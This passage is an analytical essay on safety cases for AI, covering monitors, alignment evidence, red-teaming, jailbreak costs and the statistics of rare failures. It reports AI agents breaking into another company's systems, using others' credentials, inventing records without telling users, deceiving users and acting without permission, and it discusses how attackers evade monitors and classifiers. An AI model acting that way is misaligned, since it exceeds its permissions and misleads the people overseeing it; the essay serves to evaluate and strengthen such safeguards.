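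Safety performance indicators only partly meet the demand from the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM) for evidence that a control performs to its standard. A breached indicator can publicly show that a claim is false, a test that most claims about AI safeguards lack. But the absence of a breach shows that the control performs to its standard only if a breach would have been likely had the claim been false. A safety case should therefore state, for each indicator, how likely a breach would be if the claim were false and what assumptions that estimate rests on, though the subclaims that most need an indicator often lack a good one.

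### OpenAI's safety cases and layers of protection

OpenAI moved towards this approach after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it described three safeguards that reinforce each other. Monitoring detects and responds to worrying behaviour, alignment makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely, and security measures limit what a model can reach. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it validated its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment.

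OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI wrote that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

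The accompanying guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express. Several would fit easily into a safety case. Under the guidelines, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block further work, which is close to a safety performance indicator. They should store agents' transcripts where nobody can overwrite them, so that the evidence survives an incident. They should also attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks.

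The guidelines also call for live monitoring with high recall. High recall is the right property to ask for, but a developer can't demonstrate it by counting alerts. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's later use inside the company or by customers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did not know whether the proposal would be enough, but thought that developers who fully implemented it would be far ahead of current practice.

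By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases into its own process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection and counts alignment among the company's means of preventing harm. During research, OpenAI says it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it relies heavily on sandboxing and security and trains frontier models without live internet access. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as a model is released to employees and then to the public, and the model must pass a safety review before each step.

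This order is sensible because by the time employees use a model, the developer has months of evidence gathered since training began, and employees have little use for a model that can't reach the internet or company files. But it also means that OpenAI relies more on alignment just as it removes the barriers that would contain an alignment failure. Much of the evidence for this step necessarily comes from models behind those barriers, so OpenAI has to explain in the safety case why behaviour behind them predicts behaviour outside them.

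OpenAI justifies multiple layers by arguing that if one fails, others can still prevent or limit the harm. How much they help depends on whether they fail together. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in one task out of 1,000 and a monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions in tests. If these failures are unrelated, the monitor will miss a dangerous attempt in one task out of 10,000. But if the attempts come mostly from a tendency to deceive, which also makes them harder to recognise, and the monitor misses half of them, the figure rises to one in 2,000. A process engineer would not accept the model's own behaviour and the monitor as independent layers without evidence about whether their failures are related.

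OpenAI appears to regard monitoring as the safety layer that needs protecting. According to the Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026), the company has proposed that every developer show adequate safeguards before a model crosses a capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would mainly concern whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds.

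### What evidence would let alignment carry weight

In the monitor's safety case, alignment would have to support two subclaims, that agents attempt few dangerous actions and that they do not favour actions the monitor tends to miss. Ordinary evidence can support the first to some degree. The second is much harder to establish from the monitor's reports, because it concerns how the agents behave relative to the monitor itself.

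OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of evidence. Fixed evaluations test for known failures, such as exceeding permissions or hiding an obstacle from the user. Observations from training and real work cover a wider range of tasks. In adversarial auditing, AI agents with a large computing budget vary tasks and environments to draw out bad behaviour. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI plans to make this auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

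OpenAI acknowledges that a model may recognise an evaluation and behave differently, that monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that what it sees among the company's own researchers may not carry over to other users. It also says that safeguards which block an action reduce what it can learn about how the model would have acted without them. This complicates a safety case with several layers, because a good sandbox or monitor hides some of the evidence that would test alignment.

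Safety tests can produce results that stop a release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it deceived users more than its predecessor did and pushed ahead without asking permission. This is a reason to trust such tests more than ones that have never stopped a release. But it shows only that they can detect some misaligned models, and a safety case also depends on how many they miss.

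Outside researchers are now examining a more demanding argument. Apollo Research, one of four organisations that OpenAI has engaged as assessors, will examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), reproduces them:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
- Strong evaluations and adversarial testing do not draw out subversion.
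- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

These claims are well chosen because they depend on different kinds of evidence, but they are not equally important. Two of them, that subversion was absent from evaluations and from internal use, mean much less if the reasoning behind subversion would not be detectable, since investigators might have seen it without recognizing it. An assessor could test the detectability claim on models that other researchers have deliberately trained to subvert, where the correct answer is known in advance.

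The claim about training incentives is different because it concerns causes, and Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases lack evidence about causes. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that firing birds into it is one check among many. They complain that AI developers instead call a model safe because they found nothing wrong with it at the end. Lee and colleagues would answer that nobody designs a model's behaviour line by line. Both are partly right. A developer can't trace a particular refusal to a design decision, but it does choose what data to remove, what to reward and whether to adopt an architecture that makes reasoning harder to read. It can document those choices and test their effects.

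#### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, could in principle tell whether a model stays within its permissions because it has learned to respect them or because it expects to be watched. Models of either kind might behave identically in every test. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's assessors, will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs.

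Some experimental evidence supports this role. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. They had access to the model's internals and its training data, while the unsuccessful team had neither. The experiment is valuable because the answer was known, but the successful teams also used the training data and ordinary questioning, so it does not isolate the contribution of interpretability. It also does not show how often such an investigation would miss a hidden objective that nobody had planted.

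OpenAI already uses simple classifiers of a model's internal activity as the first stage of its monitoring system. According to a 2026 report by Diario TI, it is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, and it sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic for further review. That seems about the right amount of trust to place in them. A clear sign of deception inside the model would be strong evidence against a claim that it is aligned, but finding no such sign is weaker evidence for the claim until someone has measured how often the method misses deception.

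#### Formal proof

A formal proof would remove the need to sample cases. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a system with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within that model. The guarantee would cover every input, including those no tester thought of.

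For the monitored agent, a proof is realistic only for the program that passes commands to the computer. That program can be small, and engineers could prove that it never runs a risky command without an approval. This would greatly strengthen the first subclaim in the table, as long as the definition of "risky" and the underlying machine match the proof's assumptions. Nobody can currently prove that the monitor's verdicts are right, because there is no mathematical definition of what a user authorised by typing "clean up the PR". A general proof of alignment would need such definitions for everything that matters, as well as a realistic model of the world.

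Proof is therefore more useful for reducing how much a safety case depends on alignment. If engineers can prove that an agent has no route to the backups, the safety case no longer needs a claim about whether the agent would delete them.

### Authors who look for confirmation

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the most important dangers. He found that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that assumption.

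In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases invite bias because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She thinks safety analysts should try to show that the system is unsafe. The danger of bias is obvious for an AI developer, whose staff write the argument when a finished model is ready for release.

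Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that rubber-stamp a decision. They defend safety cases, but worry that AI developers could end up with paper safety if they start the argument after the model exists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development. That is true of a good one, but Greenblatt is concerned about what people will produce under pressure, and the Nimrod safety case supports his concern.

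Defenders of the method have developed several remedies, one of which is to make authors record defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, proposed building confidence by listing these doubts and eliminating them, so that a claim with nine of ten doubts removed visibly has one left. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed a method called Assurance 2.0, ask authors to actively look for defeaters and to keep the refuted ones in the file, so that a later reviewer with the same worry can check the answer.

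Recording doubts is not enough without a rule for acting on them. When BAE Systems presented its work on the Nimrod's hazards as complete, it had left more than 40% of them "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and it did not make this clear to its customer. The doubts were on file, but no one in the process would refuse to accept the aircraft until the engineers had resolved them. For an AI system, the equivalent rule might be that a claim gets no credit while a defeater against it remains open.

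Independent challenge is another remedy, but it can fail too. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ, the Ministry of Defence's independent adviser on the Nimrod, supported the sign-off without having read BAE Systems' reports. An outside reviewer helps only if they have the time, access and incentive to find a fatal flaw. In another early paper on AI safety cases, Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which sets out why the system may be dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry considered and rejected them. They are right about the history, but a risk case could still help alongside a safety case, because it would give at least one group of people a reason to look for what Leveson wants them to find.

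Authors can also state how confident they are in each claim, which shows how small doubts add up. Suppose the operator is 95% confident in each of the monitor's five subclaims, and the top-level claim follows if all five are true. The doubts could add up to as much as 25%, which leaves confidence of at least 75% in the top-level claim. If the five are independent, confidence is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A case can therefore look nearly certain at every line and still leave roughly a one-in-four chance that its conclusion lacks support. These percentages are judgements, and a hopeful author can inflate them, but a reviewer can at least ask where each one came from.

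For the monitor, a reviewer would probably accept the subclaim that commands wait for a verdict, and could check the test results on recall. The reviewer could not settle the two subclaims that rest mostly on reasoning just by reading the argument. These are that live attempts resemble the test set and that agents do not favour actions the monitor misses. On the present evidence, the operator might reasonably let agents work overnight in a sandbox where a miss would do little damage, and keep human approval for production systems. Before giving agents more freedom, the operator would need someone to try to get a dangerous action past the monitor.

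## The view that a control is validated by determined attempts to defeat it

The operator's monitor caught 95% of its test cases, but whoever wrote those cases was not trying to beat it. An attacker would look for actions that the monitor misses and attempt only those. Advocates of adversarial testing, or red-teaming, therefore have skilled people attack a control, and they judge it by how much effort it takes to defeat.

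An average failure rate describes a control well when failures happen by chance, but much less well when someone causes them on purpose. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 1,000. If one user finds a wording that gets past it every time, the filter will miss nearly all of that user's harmful requests, while its average miss rate over all traffic barely changes. If the user then posts the wording online, the average may be out of date within hours.

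Laboratories rate a safe by how many minutes it resists an expert with specified tools, because the share of past burglaries it survived would mostly reflect who had tried. People who hold this view want to rate AI safeguards in a similar way, by the hours or dollars needed to defeat them. They worry most about universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have stopped, and a universal one works on most of the harmful questions in a field. Someone who finds one can reuse it or pass it on without repeating the work.

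Red-teaming could also strengthen the weakest part of the monitor's safety case, the assumption that agents do not favour actions the monitor tends to miss. Red-teamers deliberately favour those actions. If skilled red-teamers with plenty of time still get very little past the monitor, the operator needs the assumption much less.

### Five steps from the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests the safeguards of leading models, recommends that developers organise this evidence in five steps. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers safeguards against misuse by people who want a model's help to do harm.

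The developer begins by stating the requirement. A usage policy might say that users are not allowed to carry out cyberattacks with the model. The Institute would have the developer restate this rule for users as a requirement on the system, that its safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks. The developer should also say which attackers the requirement covers and what it assumes about them. A filter that stops a curious teenager may not stop a criminal group, so a test result means little to readers who don't know which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop.

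Next, the developer describes the safeguards it plans to use. The Institute distinguishes system safeguards, such as a filter that blocks a harmful answer, from access safeguards, which keep dangerous people from using the system. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as new attacks appear. The scheme does not cover protection against theft of the model. Developers may withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the parties.

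The developer then gathers evidence that the safeguards are good enough, which may come from red-teaming, automated attacks or tests on existing sets of harmful requests. Tests on existing sets take the fewest resources but provide the weakest evidence, since they mainly show whether the developer has dealt with known attacks. The Institute wants third parties to collect or assess the evidence. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends testing safeguards both separately and together. Separate tests show which component is weak, while combined tests can expose weaknesses that arise only when components interact.

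Because new jailbreaks appear after release, the developer also needs a plan for regular reassessment. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so. The Institute suggests asking outsiders to criticize this justification and publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

These steps would make many published claims easier to check, but they don't include a threshold for passing. A developer could follow all five, report that its red team needed 40 hours to defeat the control, and still not know whether 40 hours is enough.

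### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

The Institute and several collaborators addressed that problem in a worked example. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer can't argue that the model is incapable, so it has to argue that the safeguards make misuse too slow. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this kind of argument a control safety case.

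Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get useful answers from the protected assistant, and the developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives. Each red-teamer's results are plotted as a curve relating hours spent to requests fulfilled. Account bans would interrupt the work, so the developer leaves the accounts open, tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

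An "uplift model" converts the curves into risk. Let *a* be the number of serious attempts a year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long people will persist, and *p*(*t*) the probability that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. Then

expected damage per year = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with it, and the difference is the assistant's uplift. Safeguards enter through *p*. If a novice makes *Q* requests per unit of time to an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes an extra time *E*(*r*), then

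*p*<sub>protected</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unprotected</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

In words, the same number of answers gives the same chance of success but takes longer to collect.

For example, suppose ten people a year make a serious attempt, and eight give up after 12 weeks and two after 30. Each request to an unprotected assistant takes half a working day, and the red team finds that evading the safeguards adds a full day, so each request takes three times as long. Twelve weeks of work then achieves what four would have without safeguards, and 30 weeks achieves what ten would have.

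| | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in 12 weeks | 0.1% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Chance of success in 30 weeks | 1% | 15% | 3% |
| Expected successes a year | 0.028 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

The unprotected assistant adds about 0.59 successes a year, or one every 20 months. The protected one adds 0.072, or one every 14 years. If the developer has set a limit of 0.1 extra successes a year, the red team's result supports release.

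The conclusion depends heavily on how good the red team was. Suppose real attackers need only half a day to evade the safeguards for each request. They would then achieve in 12 and 30 weeks what they would have achieved in 6 and 15 weeks without them. If the chances of success at those points are 1% and 6%, the uplift is 0.172, well over the limit. Clymer and colleagues therefore include a separate claim that the red-teamers are more competent on average than novices and have comparable resources and strong incentives.

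The shape of the curve also matters, because safeguards that someone has to defeat only once mostly deter people who would soon have given up anyway. If a universal jailbreak takes six weeks to find, after which requests take no extra effort, a person with 30 weeks loses only six of them. The safeguards in the table set that person back the equivalent of 20 weeks.

In this scheme, red-teamers keep looking for weaknesses after release, and the developer commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month of seeing risk rise towards the limit. Clymer and colleagues use one month as a placeholder and check it by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the limit, because a novice needs time to turn answers into harm. The calculation gives the developer a deadline it can test in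 a drill, which is more useful than a general promise to monitor for misuse.

However, red-teaming measures only *E*. Experts have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage they would do. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say it makes assumptions "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". They also say the argument is hard to make when a few answers could enable serious harm or when harm could follow within days. In those cases, having a month to respond would help little.

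### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

Anthropic has published this kind of evidence for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what the model may discuss. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming but refused too many harmless requests, and that an updated version raised refusals by only 0.38%.

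Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to computing costs. The drop is a real improvement, but 4.4% is an average over a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker would use the ones that succeed. In a public challenge, someone found one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A classifier that uses little compute reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and refers about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, which reads the user's request and the model's answer together. Red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. A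 method that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The table compares the final system with three that preceded it.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real queries refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
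| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, or about ten months of full-time work for one person. None found a method that worked on all eight questions, which is good evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard for them to find. But one of them found the high-risk vulnerability in 30 hours, which a motivated hobbyist could spare, so the result does not show that every serious weakness takes hundreds of hours to find.

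The final system also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, but one discovery is too few to rank it against the other systems. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12% at that rate and 48% at the two-stage version's rate. The final system may well be stronger than both, but these counts can't show that it is stronger than the two-stage version.

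The success criterion affects all of these numbers. It suits a threat in which someone needs detailed answers to many questions. A method that answers five of the eight questions falls just short of counting as a high-risk vulnerability, but it could be enough for someone with one specific gap in their knowledge.

For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic in shadow mode, which records what a control would have done without letting it act. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Wrongful refusals can't exceed that share, so the figure is strong evidence that the system would rarely wrongly refuse ordinary users. It is less reassuring for scientists, because the low-compute classifier flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. The figure also doesn't show how many harmful requests the system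 would have let through.

Anthropic puts the improvement in refusals at 87% against the original rate of 0.38%. The improvement over the previous generation in the table is about a third. The company estimates that the classifier needs roughly 1% more compute. Developers are more likely to run a classifier on all traffic, and leave it on, if it adds little compute.

### What a failed attack shows

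A failed attack shows that a control withstood particular people, with a particular budget, attacking a particular version. Anthropic's two-stage version shows how much the people matter. No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got every question answered. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results alone would have made the system look considerably stronger than it was.

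Budgets are easier to compare when testers report them in dollars, as FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, did for four models in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, using only publicly documented techniques. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for those models was above $14,200.

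The low figures are conclusive because a successful attack proves that a control can fail. The high figure is only a lower bound for one method of searching, and it is less than half of the novice's $30,000 limit in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. A developer therefore could not use it to show that the novice would run out of money before defeating the control. FAR.AI calls its accompanying standard modest and says that meeting it does not make a model secure.

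Whether an attempt to defeat a safeguard counts as a success can depend on the definition used, as the case of Claude Fable 5 showed. In June 2026, Amazon researchers used the model to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack, and the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic suspended the model for all users but described the problem as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. A safeguard can pass a test for universal jailbreaks and still have a weakness that a government considers serious. Anthropic also argued that other companies' models could have given the same help. If so, the model provided less uplift, but its safeguard still failed.

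The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day. The model now had stronger protections, so test results from early June describe a system that customers no longer use. If the changes only added protection, the old results may still be a fair guide, but fixing one weakness can introduce another, which only a new round of attacks would reveal.

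The number of attackers matters too. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate per hour of skilled work, then Anthropic, having found none in 1,736 hours, could say with 95% confidence that similar testers would need an average of at least 580 hours to find one. Few individuals would persist that long. But if the average were 580 hours, 1,000 equally skilled people spending five hours each would find eight or nine, and only one of them would have to publish a jailbreak for others to use it. A control therefore has to withstand the combined effort of everyone who might try to defeat it and share the result, which after release can far exceed the testing any developer funds.

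Attack results are also weak evidence about accidents. The coding agent that deleted remote branches had misread an instruction and was not trying to get past any control. Red-teamers look for the easiest reliable way through a control and have no reason to explore the ordinary misunderstandings that cause accidents. For accidents, an operator still needs a failure rate from normal use.

### Vassilev's argument that no set of guardrails is complete

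Some critics think that adversarial testing cannot provide a guarantee, even in principle. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev (2025) argues that every finite set of guardrails has some prompt that will defeat it. His proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

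The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n*". Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true of some of them. Suppose a checker could prove it for one. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. That program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n*. This contradicts the proven statement about the prompt it prints, so the checker can never prove such a statement, even where it is true.

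The result is more secure than the step from it to jailbreaks. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a guardrail can block a prompt without proving anything about program length. A guardrail that refused every prompt would let no forbidden one through, so a theorem about guardrails has to account for people wanting the system to remain useful.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guardrail algorithm can block every dangerous program an agent might run while allowing every harmless one. An operator can still achieve either goal alone. A sandbox without network access stops every upload of stolen data by stopping all uploads, including harmless ones. A finite blacklist can allow every harmless program, but it always misses some of the infinitely many dangerous ones.

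Real models accept prompts of limited length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. Vassilev extends his theorem to this case, but he observes, more persuasively, that the length limits are too large for any organisation to test every possible prompt. Red-teamers will therefore only ever have tried a tiny fraction of them.

Advocates of adversarial testing can accept all of this, and Vassilev largely agrees with them about what to do. His proof shows that a defeating prompt exists but gives no way to find it, and a new rule may stop prompts that worked against the old ones. In NIST's account of the work, he recommends constant red-teaming, continual updates and preparation for quick recovery, to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. A developer can't validate the claim that nobody will ever defeat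 its filter, but it can test whether doing so takes a skilled person at least 500 hours, or whether it could repair the filter before a novice could use the answers to cause harm.

The claim about repair depends on somebody noticing the attack. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the month for repairs begins when the developer identifies the rising risk. If an attacker finds a jailbreak and keeps it private, the month may not begin until after the harm. Red-teamers help only if they find the same weakness, or one similar enough that the same repair fixes both.

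### A bounty that nobody claims

A bounty pays outsiders who report a way to defeat a control, which gives them a reason to keep looking. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a bounty on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report weaknesses, for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) explains that the company grades reports by how easily others could discover the method, how easily someone could build it into a tool, and how much new capability it gives the user. This is better than grading pass or fail because the company can record a narrow jailbreak without treating it as equal to a universal one.

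A successful claim on a bounty is strong evidence of a weakness, but a bounty with no claims is much harder to interpret. Suppose a universal jailbreak exists and takes 500 hours of skilled work to find on average, again at a constant rate. If participants put in 3,000 hours, the chance that nobody finds it is about 0.2%, so the absence of a claim is strong evidence against such a jailbreak. If they put in only 50 hours, the chance is about 90%, and the absence of a claim is almost no evidence. The announcement would be the same in both cases, with a large prize open for months and no winner.

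Developers should therefore publish how many people took part, how long they spent and what experience they had. Anthropic's programme for its first prototype did well in this respect, with 183 active participants, more than 3,000 hours of work and prizes of up to $15,000. It also helps to know that the participants could have succeeded. Red-teamers working under a similar protocol found 13 vulnerabilities in the previous generation of classifiers, although Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty's terms between rounds.

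Even skilled people who find a flaw may not report it. The prize may be too small, the rules may exclude what they found, or a criminal buyer may offer more. In Clymer and colleagues' example safety case, the developer watches black markets and buys any jailbreak whose price falls to what a novice might pay. Those prices are also evidence of how strong the control is. If working jailbreaks for a model sell for $200, the control is weak, even if its bounty has gone unclaimed for a long time.

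## The view that rare, severe failures cannot be measured well enough

Statisticians can calculate exactly how much we learn from a period in which nothing went wrong, such as one in which a bounty went unclaimed, and for catastrophes the result is discouraging. Sceptics about measurement argue that when a failure is so severe that people would tolerate it only if it almost never happened, no practicable amount of testing or live use can show that its rate is low enough. They accept that a developer can measure how often its monitor flags harmless commands or how often an agent misreads an instruction.

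### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials. The probability that it gets through all of them without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a clean record would be very unlikely, so someone who has seen a clean record can rule out large values of *p*. To find the largest value that survives at 95% confidence, set the probability of a clean record to 5%:

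(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be about 1% after 300 trials with no failures. Bridges and Casarez therefore want 299 drills without a failure before they believe that workers respond correctly 99% of the time.

The operator from earlier sections runs 10 million sessions a month. To show that its agents cause a catastrophe less than once in 10 billion sessions, it would need 30 billion sessions without one, which would take 250 years. A larger service would collect sessions faster, but it would also need a lower rate because it gives failures more opportunities, so the two effects cancel. After any period without a catastrophe, the rule of three still allows a rate that would produce three in the next period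 of equal exposure, whether the service has a thousand users or a billion. An operator therefore needs 300 years without a catastrophe to claim, from that record alone, a rate below one per century.

### Two arguments from 1993

Reliability engineers debated this question about aircraft software before anyone debated it about AI. Civil aviation requires that catastrophic failure conditions occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is not absurd, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But by the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

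Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which gives the probability of the next failure instead of a bound on the rate. An observer who starts with no opinion about the system and then sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failing should believe that it will survive a further time *t* with probability

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. So after a thousand hours without failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another thousand, and an even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours without failure. An observer can be more confident only by starting with a favourable opinion of the system, and a modest test adds little to that opinion. In one of their examples, engineers need a system with an even chance of surviving a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. They essentially have to believe the system meets that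 requirement before the test begins.

Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long a tester would wait for the first failure. For a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, a tester running ten copies would wait 114,155 years on average. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

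Both papers also examine shortcuts that engineers had proposed. One is to fix the faults found in testing and extrapolate the improvement. But common faults show up first, so each further gain takes more testing. In the test records of one command and control system, raising the average time between failures from 289 units to 1,054 took nearly 12 times as much testing. A study of some large systems found that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers then need another long run without failures to rule that out.

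Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are unrelated, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli show that testing cannot confirm that the failures are unrelated. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a tester could run the system for 100 years, most likely see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions are independent. When Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard, and different programmers get them wrong. A developer that multiplies the miss rates of a monitor and an output filter also assumes that their misses are unrelated.

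Butler and Finelli allow one exception. Testing may be practical even for very low failure rates if a system handles inputs slowly in service but a tester can feed them to it quickly. An AI developer can run thousands of simulated sessions at once, so it can collect trials much faster than an aircraft maker can. But someone still has to decide whether each trial ended in a failure, and a quiet data leak is much harder to recognise than a flight computer that has stopped.

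These limits on measurement don't rule out highly reliable software. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers who achieved such reliability wouldn't know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. Butler and Finelli conclude that industry must either lower its requirements to a level that testing can verify or stop claiming to have demonstrated them by experiment, and they like neither option. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the difficulty of demonstrating such levels by statistical testing is still recognised in a 2010 international standard for electronic safety systems.

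### A failure rate without a settled denominator

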